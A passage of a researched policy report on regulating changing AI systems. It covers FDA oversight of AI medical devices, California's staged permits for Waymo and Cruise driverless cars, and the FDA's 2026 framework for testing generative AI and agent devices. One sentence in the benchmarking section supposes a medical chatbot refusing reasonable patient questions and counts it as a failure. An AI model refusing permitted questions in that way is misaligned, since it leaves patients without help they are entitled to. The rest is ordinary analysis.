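### Watching devices in use

FDA officials accept that premarket tests don't establish how a model will perform elsewhere. Paulsen's slides in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (2024) quote agency leaders who thought it increasingly evident that AI needs monitoring where people use it. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance discusses plans to detect *data drift*, a change in the inputs a model receives. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure real-world performance. Congress has since told the agency to report, within 90 days of receiving its 2026 funding, whether it needs new powers for this, according to the Congressional Research Service.

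Small samples also make monitoring difficult. Suppose a hospital's software for detecting misplaced feeding tubes drops from 90% sensitivity to 80%. To have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 70 confirmed misplaced tubes. If it sees one a week, that takes 16 months. Pooling results from many hospitals is faster but can hide a problem at one of them. Treatment can also make a correct alert look false in the records, such as when a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers.

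Because nobody can monitor every device closely, Paragon Health Institute (2025) proposes concentrating on those whose outputs are unpredictable and whose errors could seriously harm patients, and leaving the others to existing safety rules. This would save effort, but someone would have to decide beforehand which devices are predictable. The Epic model was a fairly simple formula that gave the same score for the same inputs, yet it performed poorly in Michigan.

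Recalls give a partial view of what goes wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. The other 94% of devices did not necessarily work well, because a recall requires someone to notice a fault and trace it to the device. That is most likely when software crashes or mislabels an image. A model that misses a few more tumours at one hospital could go on doing so for years without being recalled.

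### Judging the developer

The FDA also tried assessing the company that writes the software, a more radical way to handle frequent updates. In 2017 it launched the Software Precertification pilot and chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

Under this design, the FDA would first appraise a company's record on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". That single appraisal could cover many products and updates. The risk of each product would then determine how much review it needed. A precertified company could release lower-risk software without premarket review, and its riskier software would get a shortened review. In return, the company would collect data on how its products performed in use and share them with the agency.

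As with aircraft software, evidence of good practice doesn't show that a particular program works. A company can have an excellent safety culture and still train a sepsis model on a misleading label.

The pilot could not measure how large this problem was. The FDA had no power to waive the normal review, so no company could release a product based on its appraisal alone. The agency had to work mainly within the De Novo route, which is open only to new types of device, and companies offered few suitable products. Even if nine products had launched successfully, the true failure rate could still have been 28%. The FDA had also selected the companies from volunteers, so a fair test would have needed to compare them with ordinary applicants.

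Companies change as well. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, and Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. An appraisal of a company's people and procedures in 2017 might have been of little use in judging the company a few years later, though neither event shows that a product was unsafe.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. The agency's powers apply to devices, and it decides on each device by reviewing the device itself. It could not require companies in the pilot to supply the information it needed about their organisations, or reserve a new device type for precertified companies. Once it had classified a product through De Novo, a company that had never been appraised could cite that product as a predicate and benefit from the lighter review. Three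 Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had questioned the programme's legal basis in 2018.

Congress did not grant the new powers. Three months after the report, it passed the law on change control plans, which keeps review focused on the product. Some newer laws on frontier AI instead place duties on the developer.

### What a plan can and cannot list

A change is suitable for a plan if the maker can describe it beforehand and name a test that would settle whether it is safe. Adding support for a new scanner and retraining on more images of the same kind both qualify. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The EU's AI Act also exempts predetermined changes from a new assessment, but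 *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a maker must give.

Replacing the whole model is a hard case because the new model can pass every test of average accuracy and still behave differently. If two models each catch 360 of 400 misplaced tubes, each misses 40. Those may be different tubes, so up to 80 patients could get a different result after the update. Radiologists who had learned where the old model was weak would be watching for the wrong errors. A plan could limit how often the two versions may disagree. Fibresolve's versions agreed on 290 of 300 patients, partly because version 2 contains version 1.

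Some changes have no obvious test. Software that answers open-ended questions has no fixed list of right answers to be checked against. As of June 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Makers can test a model that learns from each new patient only while it stays within limits they have already explored.

Other changes come from the hospital using the software. It may buy a new blood analyser, start admitting sicker patients or cut the staff who double-check the program's results. The FDA's guidance lets a maker name drift as a trigger for retraining, but the maker won't know about these changes unless it receives data from that hospital.

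## Driverless cars and permission granted in stages

A driverless taxi company gets data on how its software performs in use, because it usually runs the cars itself and can record every trip. A regulator can therefore let the company start small and review the cars' record before allowing each expansion, as California does. The US federal government requires no permission before a driverless car goes on the road. Britain and a United Nations forum have chosen to require official approval before use. Under the UN rules, that approval is based largely on the developer's written argument that the car is safe.

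### Who decides, and when

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards that cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but don't test how well a computer drives. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force (Inside Global Tech, 2026). NHTSA, the road safety agency, therefore acts mostly after problems occur. It requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and it oversees recalls, which for driving software usually mean an over-the-air update. In 2026 it moved to renew the reporting requirement with less paperwork. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand the agency's authority and seek to replace the states' separate rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

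California has filled the gap with permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without a safety driver, and a third for "deployment", which means public use. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Revised DMV rules set stricter safety criteria for permits and require more reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. Police can now cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, and emergency officials can order a fleet to clear an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

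Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to judge whether a vehicle can travel "safely and autonomously" before authorising it. The *Automated Vehicles* consultation explains that the minister must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles. That statement is still a draft, which the government published in June 2026, and Future Transport News gave September 9 as the deadline for comments. The Act requires the principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law firm CMS expects the full scheme, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. Until then, Britain has a pilot programme but no authorised vehicles.

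The UN rules are also unfinished. On June 24, 2026, the forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted two versions, one binding and one a template. The binding version, Regulation 185, cannot take effect before late January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on July 30 with six months to object. It fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected both versions to take effect sooner, in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The template is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide whether to use it. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy it into law.

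### Widening the operational design domain

A California permit specifies an operational design domain, and these limits can differ greatly between companies. On September 30, 2021, the DMV issued deployment permits to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Cruise could run driverless cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph. Waymo could drive at up to 65 mph in parts of two counties, but only with a safety driver on board.

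Waymo's limits have since widened a great deal. The table compares its first driverless testing permit with the domain in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The details of the first permit come from Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) and Streetsblog California's *Driverless Cars Are Coming to Silicon Valley* (2018).

| | October 2018, testing | November 2025, public service |
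|---|---|---|
| Area | Mountain View and a few nearby cities | Large parts of Northern and Southern California |
| Roads | City streets, rural roads, highways | All types, including freeways |
| Speed limits | Up to 65 mph | All |
| Weather | Fog and light rain | All except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Hours | Day and night | Day and night |

The November 2025 change added Sacramento, San Diego and a new vehicle model, but did not change the conditions on roads, speeds and weather. To start carrying passengers in San Diego, Waymo needed the DMV's approval and also had to update its passenger safety plan and get the utilities commission to accept it.

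Each kind of widening needs its own evidence. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs nearly five times the distance it needs at 30 mph. Rain lengthens that distance and can also blur the car's view. A new area is harder to assess because it differs in ways nobody has listed. A domain that allows "rain" also does not distinguish a wet street from a flooded one. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May 2026 because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas.

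Waymo can also set tighter limits than its permit does, for example by keeping cars off certain roads at certain hours. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over and stopping. It can only do this if it recognises that it has left its domain. Waymo's declared domain covered freeways at permitted speeds and in permitted weather, and nothing in it excluded lanes closed for road works.

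A company could widen an agent's permissions in the same way. The agent might first draft emails, then send them to colleagues, then to customers, and later make payments up to a limit. Driving is an easier case because a regulator can see which road a car is on and count its exposure in miles. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, think rules for things like self-driving vehicles are too specific to the activity to support general conclusions.

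### How a safety case works

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative told the forum that the UN regulation, which sets no fixed driving test, relies less on pass/fail criteria than on the company's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Nuclear and railway engineers have long used safety cases, and some AI developers have borrowed the method for frontier models.

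Road works show how one branch of such a case might look.

- *Claim.* On freeways in the declared domain, the car does not enter a lane closed for road works.
- *Argument.* The claim holds if the car detects the closure in time, understands that the lane is closed, and then either takes another path or stops safely.
- *Evidence.* The developer has recordings of drives past real closures, track tests with cones in different layouts, simulations of rare layouts, and a comparison of the simulator with real drives.

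An assessor can challenge the evidence, the argument or the claim. The evidence may not include closures marked by only a few widely spaced cones. The argument may not account for a parked truck that hides the warning sign. The claim may be too narrow if it omits lanes that a police car has blocked. Even if the cars have passed 600 closures without a mistake, the zero-failure bound still allows an error rate as high as 1 closure in 200, so a fleet that meets 100 closures a day could enter one every other day.

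Under the UN rules, an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case, and can also audit the company's safety management, ask for demonstrations and require more tests. The company must show that its simulator is credible before it can rely on the results. The British scheme has yet to settle such details, but the Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to compare this with the safety principles.

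After approval, the company has to keep collecting evidence and report serious events. If even one car is found in a closed lane, the claim above is false, and an investigation should show whether detection, understanding or planning failed. The developer then has to repair that part and recheck everything that depended on it. A software update requires the same work even if nothing has gone wrong, since changing how the car detects cones may make the old test results irrelevant.

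The approach suits software that changes, because an assessor can trace which evidence an update affects. But the developer writes the safety case and has an incentive to find it convincing. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the engineers assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway and treated the case as paperwork. The UN standard also leaves much to judgement. It requires driving at least as safe as that of a competent and careful human but sets no numerical threshold, so two authorities could read the same evidence differently. Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, so approval by the least demanding authority counts in all of them.

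### What 270 million miles can show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) whether test driving could settle the matter without so much judgement. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as an independent trial, the number of miles without a death needed to show a lower rate with 95% confidence is

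ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were about as safe as people, measuring their fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on sale.

Waymo has since driven about that distance with nobody at the wheel. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also reports the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

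The difference in injuries is too large to be explained by chance. Kalra and Paddock put the national rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 208 injuries in 270 million miles, and an 82% cut would leave 37. With chance variation, that count could plausibly fall between 26 and 51, which would still be a reduction of at least 75%. Bias is a bigger worry than chance, since Waymo did the analysis and had to estimate how often people crash on similar roads. In its January letter, the company described its benchmarks as covering surface streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways.

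The record is much less conclusive about deaths. Human drivers at the national rate would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In one, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Other drivers appear to have caused both crashes, but both belong in the comparison because the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault. If those two were the only deaths through June 2026, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to twice it. The drop in serious crashes makes the lower end more likely. That inference assumes that injury and death rates rise and fall together for software as they do for people, but a program might avoid most ordinary collisions and still fail badly in some rare situation.

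Both calculations also treat the miles as trials of one product. Waymo had reported 127 million miles through September 2025, so more than half of the total came in the following nine months, and the company kept updating its software throughout. If the newest version has driven 20 million miles without a death, those miles alone rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Pooling all the versions is reasonable if updates rarely make anything worse. Waymo could support that assumption by publishing results for each version and road type, because a pooled average would hide an update that improved city driving but made freeway driving worse.

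### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise had completed every stage of California's process by August 10, 2023, when the utilities commission allowed it and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, which was 75 days after the commission's vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver.

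The DMV did not see the full video until half of those 22 days had passed. The agency accused Cruise of first showing it a version that ended when the car stopped, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had meant to show regulators the whole video, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not told them that the car had dragged the woman. On either account, the DMV lacked information that Cruise held, and this delayed its decision to revoke.

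The earlier stages had little chance of revealing the fault. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that such an accident, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, and they would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million for a 95% chance of at least one case. Scenario analysis could have found the fault sooner. Pulling over was the car's standard safe response, and an assessor who asked when it would be dangerous could have identified the obvious case of a person under the car.

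The permits did limit the damage. Cruise had 950 cars to recall nationwide, and it paused all driverless operations two days after the suspension. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### California bars Waymo from freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May 2026. Waymo paused freeway service in May, filed a recall in June and returned to freeways later in the year.

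On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that the agency had already imposed restrictions and seen corrective actions after similar incidents on May 18. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no cars collided. It stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, and *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported a further recall later that month.

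The DMV could restrict freeway driving alone because it had divided its permission into parts. The restriction covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), so on freeways the company is back at the first stage, where it can test with trained staff at the wheel. Its cars continue to carry passengers on city streets, where its evidence is strongest. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

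The review of the repair is harder to defend. The DMV knew about this failure in May, and the same kind of failure recurred in November. Either the tests of the new software did not resemble the closures the cars later met, or too few were run on real freeways to reveal the remaining problems. Under the federal recall system, the manufacturer proposes the remedy and usually judges for itself whether it works. A permit that reopened freeways only after a set number of supervised passes through construction zones would have given the DMV a result to check.

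Waymo can fairly object that nobody was injured, and that some passengers who lose a freeway ride will travel with a more dangerous human driver. Whether the ban leads to more deaths depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, which we can't tell from the 82% figure if most of the miles behind it come from city streets. Workers on foot in a closed lane have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so the DMV did not need to wait for someone to be hit before treating repeated entries as dangerous.

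### The public as part of the test

Staged permission makes other people on the road part of the experiment. Volunteers in a drug trial give consent and can leave, but the woman the Cruise car dragged had never agreed to take part, and a pedestrian who objects to driverless cars has no way to avoid them.

Defenders reply that some evidence can be gathered only on public roads, and that society already accepts this with learner drivers. Waiting also has a downside, because tens of thousands of Americans die in crashes every year. Kalra and David Groves modelled both options in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) and found that allowing cars onto the road when they are slightly safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. That argument assumes the cars are already safer, which the early stages are meant to test.

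Staging limits how much harm a bad system can do. Suppose a company's cars are twice as deadly as human drivers. They would cause about 0.1 extra deaths on average over 10 million miles, and about three over 270 million. But a small stage also yields little evidence, since 10 million miles without a death rule out only rates above 30 per 100 million miles. Regulators therefore have to rely on more frequent warning signs, such as minor collisions, hard braking and wrong turns into closed lanes, and stop the cars quickly when these appear. The comparison with learner drivers is weaker here, because a software fault can affect the whole fleet, whereas a learner's bad habit affects only one car.

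None of this provides public consent, though elected bodies can give a form of it on the public's behalf. San Francisco officials opposed the August 2023 expansion, but the state commission approved it. Under Britain's Act, a driverless service that resembles a taxi will need the consent of the local licensing authority.

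## Generative AI and agents as medical devices

Nobody can list everything a patient might type into a medical chatbot the way a regulator can list the roads on which a driverless car may drive. These chatbots use generative AI, which composes new text or images instead of choosing among fixed answers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026, describes how the agency might review these products. The paper does not change policy, and the FDA left open whether existing law allows the approaches it describes.

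After the paper came out, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) nonetheless cites UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language-model function. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Both accounts can be right if the protocol determines the medical decisions and the language model is used only for the conversation.

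### Why the FDA finds them hard to review

A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary. Suppose it gives a dangerous reply to one question once in every 50 attempts. A tester who asks once has a 98% chance of seeing a safe reply, and would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one. A computer can easily ask 1,000 questions 150 times each, but a doctor who spent one minute judging each reply would need 2,500 hours.

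Generative AI devices can also have a broad range of uses. A maker may declare that its chatbot explains cholesterol results, but a patient can then ask it about chest pain. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA doubts testers can cover a representative sample of inputs and outputs, as they do for ordinary software.

Performance can drift after release because the patients change or because someone edits the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on. Many products are built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company supplies. The product's maker may not control that model and may know little about its training data or weaknesses, so an update by the supplier could suddenly alter the medical product.

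### Independence and harm

The FDA proposes to judge a function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

| Function | Independence | Harm if wrong |
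|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Directs action | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | More limited |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

The stroke function carries the most risk. The chest-pain function also ranks high, even though it only provides information. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash ranks low.

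The agency would judge an output by what it does, not how the maker words it, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. It would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, since a chatbot that begins with general facts can end up telling the patient what to do. It would count sending too many or too few people to hospital as a harm.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to an existing standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity. On that reading, independence is a proxy for the chance that nobody catches a mistake, but an imperfect one, because that chance also depends on the supervisor. If a program recommends a wrong dose in 1% of cases and the supervising doctor catches nine of every ten errors, 0.1% of patients get the wrong dose. If the doctor is rushed and catches only half, the figure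 rises to 0.5%, although the product's position on the grid is the same. Boeing made a similar assumption about how quickly pilots would notice MCAS.

Makers can't yet use the grid to decide what to submit. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA doesn't explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid calls for, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

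### An examination, then practice

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to pre-market review, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. It has two parts, *benchmarking* and *clinical confirmation*. In both, the maker would test the final product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the foundation model. That matters because the maker's instructions, reference documents and filters can make the same model safer or more dangerous.

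Benchmarking means running the product through many standardised tests without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a maker would choose the ones relevant to its product's use and risk. Three cover safety, four cover clinical skill, two cover how well performance holds up across conditions and patient groups, and one covers agents.

A chatbot that tells people with new symptoms where to seek care would be tested with several simulated patients. One might begin with heartburn and mention pain down the left arm only in the fifth message, and the testers would record how long the chatbot took to call it an emergency. Another might try to talk the chatbot into giving advice outside its declared use. The chatbot would also fail if it refused reasonable questions. The testers would repeat cases with different wording and with the symptoms in a different order. The maker would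 set the scoring and pass marks before testing.

A high test score may still overstate how well a model will perform with real patients. According to the FDA's minutes of an agency meeting in November 2024, one of its scientists warned that developers can fit a model too closely to a standard dataset. The training data may also include questions from public tests. If a model has memorised 40% of the questions and answers 75% of the rest correctly, it scores 85%, but the extra ten points will not carry over to real patients.

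Expert graders are expensive, so the FDA allows that a language model could do the grading instead. It would expect the grader, like a human one, to be independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the product's underlying model. That might not be enough, because two companies can train models on much the same medical text, and a grader that has learned the same outdated advice as the product would mark that advice correct.

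Clinical confirmation would then check how the product performs in real or realistic use. The FDA lists five methods, each generally more rigorous than the last and exposing patients to more risk:

1. running the product on past messages or records from real patients;
2. "shadow deployment", in which it works on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
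4. review of real cases by clinicians; and
5. a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need the last of these methods, but the cheaper ones have a particular weakness for chatbots. A chatbot's second question depends on the patient's first answer, and a chatbot whose output is hidden can't ask the patient anything. Old transcripts have the same problem because they contain answers to a doctor's questions. Neither method shows whether patients follow the chatbot's advice.

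Testing also takes more conversations when emergencies are rare. To show that the chatbot misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, the maker needs to test it on about 60 emergencies and find no misses. If one conversation in 100 involves a real emergency, that takes about 6,000 conversations.

The FDA has not decided what standard of care a generative AI device should have to match. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possibilities, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes a third, whatever care the patient would otherwise get, including none. A chatbot slightly worse than the median clinician would fail the second test, but might pass the third easily in a town where the nearest appointment is six weeks away. Lenz complains that the paper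 offers no guidance on how makers should write the requirements that determine pass marks, and thinks that question should have come first.

### What an examination proves about a doctor

The FDA credits the idea partly to what it calls two recent studies. Eglovitch reports that they found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules and proposed examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting instead. Innolitics names three works that the agency cites: an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and an article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). The FDA probably means the two from 2026.

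An American doctor normally needs a medical degree, a pass in a three-part examination and at least a year of supervised hospital training before a state will let her practise alone. The examination samples only a small part of medicine, but it works because human abilities tend to be correlated. A candidate who can choose the right drug for a complicated heart patient can almost certainly also remember what the patient said two minutes ago, so examiners don't test that. They can also assume that she hasn't memorised every published question.

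An early version of ChatGPT made headlines in 2023 with a passing score on the US medical licensing examination. The score didn't show that it was ready for patients, because examiners take some skills for granted in a person that were in doubt for the model. For example, a model may answer a specialist's question correctly and then give a different answer when a patient describes the same symptoms in dialect. Doctors can be inconsistent too, but examiners have long experience of how doctors go wrong. Several of the FDA's ten elements, such as rewording or repeating a case, test abilities that a human examination mostly leaves out. These tests provide better evidence of whether a model is ready for patients, but they cover only the weaknesses that somebody has thought to test.

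Software errors also repeat across patients and products. If two doctors each miss a certain cancer in 10% of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are independent, a second opinion cuts the share of missed cancers to 1%. If both opinions come from products built on the same model, the share could stay at 10%. Doctors trained in the same way share some blind spots, so the actual figure for two doctors is higher than 1%. But one doctor's bad habit reaches a few thousand patients, while a popular model's could reach millions. A product that matches the median clinician on average could therefore still do harm in a pattern that no group of clinicians would produce.

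In other respects, software is easier to examine than a doctor. An examiner can test a program on 100,000 questions overnight, repeat the test after every update and replay the exact case it got wrong, which no medical board can do with a doctor. Software also needs re-examination more, because a supplier's update can replace the model without changing the interface, whereas a newly licensed doctor is the same person who passed the examination.

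### Information about the foundation model

To learn more about that model, the FDA suggests that its developer could voluntarily submit a *master file*, an existing kind of confidential file. It would describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and how the developer notifies customers of updates. A device maker could then, with permission, refer to the file without seeing its contents. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to drug reviews, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company.

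With a master file, the FDA would not have to ask every chatbot company about the same model. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the company would remain responsible even for parts it can't inspect. The scheme's main weakness is that it's voluntary. Medical products may be a small part of a model developer's business, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose.

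A file also describes only one version of a supplier's model. The FDA asks how makers should detect changes in the model, and whether a predetermined change control plan could cover them. Hall Render doubts that makers can specify many such changes in advance. A contract that keeps the old version running until the maker has repeated its tests would help more than a description of the new version.

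### Agents in the clinic

The questions about agents are the least developed part of the paper. The FDA asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they use external tools, carry out long chains of actions and leave fewer chances for human review, but it doesn't propose separate rules for them. Many medical agents, such as those that draft notes or coordinate appointments, may fall outside its authority. An agent that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action could fall within it.

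The benchmark for agents covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step. Testers would need to run complete tasks, not just separate steps, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole task without a mistake only 82% of the time. Some mistakes are harmless or easily corrected, so testers would also need to check what happened to the patient's record, prescriptions and appointments.

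The principle of testing the final product "as configured" also depends on a settled configuration. If a hospital connected an approved agent to its ordering system a year later, the agent would move along the FDA's first axis even though its maker had changed nothing. The maker would have to block new connections, or the hospital would have to test them.

### Less proof before sale, more checking after it

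The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring. It describes three kinds of monitoring: the maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every change, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and software could check for signs of drift.

An Innolitics writer who has lobbied the agency for this change since 2024 considers it the most important idea in the paper. He argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. He also argues that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. He is right that a study's results soon go out of date, but his company sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, who would save money under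 the change.

The harm to patients depends on how quickly monitoring detects problems. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one out of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians review 100 conversations a week. They would need about 3,000 reviews, or 30 weeks, for a 95% chance of seeing a single example, by the zero-failure calculation. If the chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, it would give about 2,100 dangerous replies in that time. A filter that selected the riskiest tenth of conversations, including all the dangerous ones, would reduce this to three weeks and 210 replies. The FDA asks whether software could supervise the product in this way and how to check that software.

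Three thousand simulated conversations before launch could have found the same fault without hurting anybody, provided the simulated patients resembled real ones. Leaving faults to be found after launch therefore makes more sense for advice about rashes than for advice about chest pain, and for faults that no simulation would reveal.

Lenz says the FDA has long allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence of a device's effectiveness, but in her firm's experience has been reluctant to accept it in practice. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, whereas most of the proposals for testing before sale fit existing procedures. Without such powers, the agency could end up relying on the kind of promises that drug companies have often been slow to keep.

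### More than 500 comments

The public could comment until October 19. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 submissions, with widely differing advice. Business groups and doctors' organisations had different concerns.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid's two axes but calls for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. The Chamber fears that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products for a better position on the grid instead of reducing risk. It also objects to treating every product for patients as riskier than one for doctors, and wants the grid to guide decisions about evidence without becoming a new classification system.

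The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency". It wants makers to show that a product can do specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to escalate, without implying that the product is competent as a person is. This is a sound answer to the problem with examinations, because it doesn't infer one ability from another. But a list of tasks can be incomplete, and patients will ask the chatbot about things that aren't on it.

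Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors lobbied the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. This is true of the model itself, since a clinic can hardly run 150,000 test conversations, but developers often can't see the local conditions in which it is used. At the FDA's 2024 meeting, a speaker named Dreyer suggested also giving duties to those who deploy the software, according to the agency's minutes.

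The disagreement over whether the FDA needs new methods predates the paper. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so a product that practises medicine could be regulated by both or by neither.

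Formal rules may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later. Some products are already reaching patients under temporary arrangements.

### Treating patients before authorisation

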